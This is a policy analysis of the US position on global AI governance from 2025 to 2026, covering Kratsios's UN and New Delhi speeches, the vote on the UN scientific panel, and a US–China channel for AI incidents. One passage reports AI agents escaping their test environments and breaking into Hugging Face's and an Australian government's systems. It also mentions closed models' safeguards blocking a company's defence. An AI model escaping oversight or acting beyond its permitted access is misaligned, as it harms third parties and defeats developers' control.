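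Wright was more disappointed with American AI experts than with Trump, from whom he had expected little. He complained that most of them, including many in AI safety, said little about international governance. The laboratory employees who signed the red lines appeal that week were an exception. David Krueger, an AI researcher who had also signed it, told Wright that everyone he talked to in the safety community had favoured international cooperation five or ten years earlier. Then, Krueger thought, people "went to Washington and started playing insider politics".

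Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia, praised the speech as highly consequential and "respectful but firm" in tone. In his summary, Kratsios told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy and reminded it who was "driving the AI train globally". American companies did lead the field, and a UN agreement that they and their government ignored would not accomplish much. But the UN had no power to dictate American AI policy even before the speech.

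Some analysts who were not defending Kratsios raised better arguments for keeping AI governance away from the UN than his attack on "ideological fixations". The Stimson Center observed that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects 1945 and that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus. A treaty that takes years to negotiate may regulate systems that nobody uses any more. CSIS asked how non-democratic governments might influence the UN process, and noted that many developing countries wanted governments to shape the scientific panel, whereas Western countries tended to prefer independent experts.

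### How the coverage paraphrased Kratsios

The most common mistake was to describe the rejection as broader than it was. CSIS wrote that the United States opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives", and that Kratsios had also signalled scepticism of voluntary agreements. He mentioned neither. Because the United States had refused to sign the voluntary declaration in Paris, CSIS's reading was a fair guess about policy, but it was not an accurate report of the speech. That same week, the State Department promised to advocate its own approaches to international governance. Reports that Kratsios had rejected all oversight were also too broad, since a government can oppose central control and still accept inspections or reporting.

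Steidler exaggerated in the administration's favour by claiming Kratsios had declared that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". Kratsios had spoken of standing at the forefront and of making American AI a global gold standard, but he did not say how long either would last.

Axios quoted Kratsios's sentence in full, but under a headline about the world pushing ahead on AI safety "with or without the U.S.". It wrote that much of the rest of the world was "slowing down to set rules", citing the launch of the UN's Dialogue as evidence. The Dialogue cannot set rules, so Axios made it sound much more like the process Kratsios had attacked than it is.

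Digital Watch came closest to Kratsios's wording in its headline, which said that the United States rejected "a centralised AI rulebook". That keeps the idea of central control but narrows global governance to a set of rules. But the article reported Washington as arguing that the UN was the wrong venue for managing AI, which goes beyond what Kratsios told the Council. It also called him "then head" of OSTP, although he still held the job.

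The Associated Press story in Newsday did not mention Kratsios or the United States' objection to global governance of AI. It quoted speakers from Britain, Greece, Sierra Leone, Somalia and Algeria, and described leaders as acknowledging AI's capabilities while urging caution.

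## How the position was repeated and tested in 2026

Kratsios spoke against global governance of AI at two more large international events in 2026, in February and September, using different words each time. Between the two speeches, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. By the end of September, the administration had agreed with China to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

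### New Delhi and the vote on the scientific panel

In February Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit of 2025. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the governments there, adding that the administration had said this many times.

At the Security Council in 2025, Kratsios had rejected only efforts "by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". In New Delhi he rejected global governance without mentioning international bodies asserting centralized control, so the line covers even arrangements that governments make voluntarily among themselves. His next sentence brought back some of the earlier wording, warning that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". He may well have meant the short line as shorthand for the long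 one, but people quote short lines by themselves, and read that way it is a much broader policy.

He was also more direct about the UN than he had been at the Security Council. He said too many forums, including the Global Dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", a complaint about the Dialogue's tone rather than its powers. He advised governments that wanted to put their people first not to join projects that were "purely symbolic" or that required them to give up their self-determination. A government could reject almost any agreement on those grounds, since it could call a voluntary one symbolic and a binding one a loss of self-determination. The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's closing declaration, which was voluntary, a year after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

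Kratsios argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying the world had left it unrealized for decades. Pedro Sánchez had drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear history when he praised the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both could be right, because governments can stifle an industry at home and still need inspectors to check one another's facilities.

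Kratsios said in the speech that policy frameworks to safeguard the public interest, including regulatory ones, were "necessary to earn the public's trust". He favoured updating the existing rules for each sector and wanted American legislators to write a national framework that would protect children, workers and intellectual property. He objected to who would make the rules rather than to regulation as such, and said that AI governance "must be local".

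Much of the rest described what the United States was offering other countries. He announced a programme to include foreign companies in American AI exports, an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services. He pointed to American development agencies and a new World Bank fund as ways to help poorer countries pay. The World Bank has nearly as many member states as the UN, so the administration was evidently willing to work through international bodies when they helped spread American technology.

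That same month the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, and the American delegation objected that the UN was overreaching its mandate. The United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote in August 2025, and the panel had gained no powers since. The vote is therefore better evidence of the administration's objection even to an advisory UN body than any of the speeches are.

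### Rival groupings in June and July

On 25 June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", and that the administration rejected efforts to create a global governance framework.

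Helberg argued less against the UN than against governments that want to do without American suppliers. He criticised "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology within its borders, and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Kratsios had made a similar point in New Delhi, where he called complete self-containment unrealistic for any country. He is right, since even the United States depends on foreign factories for its most advanced chips. The view also suits the United States as the largest exporter of AI. A government that followed both men's advice would refuse UN rules and buy much of its AI from abroad.

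A declaration of shared principles is a modest form of international AI governance, the kind the State Department promised in September 2025 to promote.

In July governments met in Geneva for the first full Global Dialogue. The same month, China launched a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Beijing pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. CSIS had predicted in 2025 that China would fill the space the United States left at the UN. China did move into that space, but partly by building its own organisation outside the UN.

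### Trump and Kratsios at the UN in September

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In his speech to the debate on 22 September, Trump said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported.

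Trump also announced that his government would now call AI "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so the change makes American statements harder to interpret. An official who rejects global control of superintelligence seems to be rejecting limits on the most dangerous systems anyone could build, but he may also be talking about chatbots.

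The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios again spoke for the United States. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's report, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he totally rejected any attempt to build a globalist system for controlling superintelligence. He saw no grounds for pausing the technology's development or confining it within new structures of global governance. He said the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people.

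The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as also warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The word "drift" marks a change from 2025, when he objected to international bodies that claimed control. He now assumed that governments would discuss AI and objected to where the discussion might lead. This objection is close to what the American delegate told the General Assembly in August 2025, that governments had no need to agree on common understandings. Drift is a more realistic worry than centralized control, but no forum can resolve it, since almost any agreement reached through discussion could count as drift.

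Several incidents had meanwhile made the subject less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026).

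These incidents show AI systems acting outside their developers' control and, in Australia's case, against a foreign government. They do not prove that AI could destroy humanity, the danger Kratsios had called "so-called existential risk" a year earlier. Robert Wright had asked in 2025 how national sovereignty would protect people from harm that begins abroad. Australia's laws did not keep the agent out, and the reports of Kratsios's speech do not suggest that he had an answer for countries in Australia's position.

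### What the Council heard from others

Bengio briefed the Council again, now as co-chair of the scientific panel that the United States had voted against. Three company heads joined him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each of them wanted.

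Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments and adopt common tests for models and a system for reporting serious incidents.

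Most of the briefers' proposals could work without a central authority. National regulators can use the same test, and governments can warn one another by telephone. Bengio went furthest by calling for the most advanced AI to be licensed. Kratsios's objection would apply if an international body issued the licences, but not if each government issued its own. Kratsios replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause, which answered a demand circulating that month but did not address most of what the briefers proposed.

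In 2025 Kratsios could present American companies as the alternative to international rules. That became harder a year later, when Altman and Amodei, who head two of the leading companies, asked for such rules in the same chamber. Altman said the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters.

But companies also have interests, and Roytburg points out that a few well-funded developers can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Delangue gave the Council an example of how safety measures can backfire. When Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked it, so it turned to an open model from China. He thought the bigger danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. Delangue's example is the sort of evidence Kratsios did not give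 in 2025 for his claim that overregulation leads to centralization, although the companies themselves, not a regulator, had imposed the safeguards.

Other governments were divided much as they had been the year before. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported in Chinese for Xinhua that France's foreign minister, who chaired the Security Council meeting, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted safe systems and transparent companies, and said people would get the full benefit of AI only if it was regulated. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight. Russia's delegate put human control of AI first but said, much as Kratsios had, that each state should decide on such controls for itself.

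Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as thinly veiled criticism of American export controls on advanced chips, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. For a country that cannot buy the best chips, Washington's policy is already a form of outside control, and Kratsios's praise of sovereignty did not change that.

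### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

While Trump and Kratsios were rejecting global schemes in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was negotiating with China there. The talks originated in a May summit where Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had discussed AI regulation. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under this administration.

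On 20 September Bessent proposed that the US and Chinese governments alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

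Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, and China's foreign ministry added that they would discuss the technology's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, called the one-page Chinese statement light on details and wrote that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides planned a separate dialogue on AI by November, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Xi had agreed to use the new term as well.

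The channel's usefulness will depend on the missing details. Companies usually learn of an incident before their government does, so a government can only pass on what its companies tell it. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report one. Each side has a reason not to report a failure that would reveal what its best models can do.

On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan. In a speech in New York, he said that Trump had ordered the dialogue and that it would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

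The arrangement is consistent with what Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025, because it gives no international body any authority and leaves each government free to regulate AI as it likes. He had also praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and two presidents agreeing to warn each other of danger is a fair example of that. The arrangement is harder to reconcile with his shorter statement in New Delhi. A channel between two countries is not literally global, but these two build most of the world's leading AI models. If they agreed on a common way to assess models before release, other countries would be affected without having had any say.

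Roytburg sees the proposal as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent. That is a fair description of Trump, who wrote on the morning of his meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". It fits Kratsios less well, because he had not opposed deals between governments. Still, by making the offer, Bessent in effect admitted that some AI dangers cross borders and that the United States needs a foreign government's help with them, which Kratsios had not said in 2025.

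The bilateral form also leaves out other countries. In the Australian case, a warning from the United States to China would not have helped Australia. Amodei's proposed notification system would have covered more countries, and it would not have needed a regulator either.

### Reactions, and Trump's remarks in November

Much of the commentary in September described the United States as alone. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasted the American position with that of China, which it said did not oppose international oversight within the UN.

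Gold's description suits Trump better than Kratsios. Trump had written "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, which prosecutes people under existing laws, generally after they have done harm. But Kratsios had told the Council that American legislators would make new laws. The United States was also not alone on the narrower question of whether states or international bodies should set controls, since Russia took much the same view.

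Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave things as they were. Standing beside him later that day, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control". Roytburg noted that speakers at the Security Council had used similar language. Xi's phrase commits China to very little, and China had reasons to sound responsible while it asked for looser chip controls, but Xi, unlike Trump, was willing to talk about control in public.

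Trump softened his tone in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

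The second remark is in one way broader than anything Kratsios had told the UN. Kratsios objected to rules from international bodies and urged governments to write their own. Trump objected to strong rules no matter who makes them, and he was speaking to leaders who can pass them. A country that adopted its own strict AI law would go against Trump's advice while doing what Kratsios had told the Security Council every government should do.
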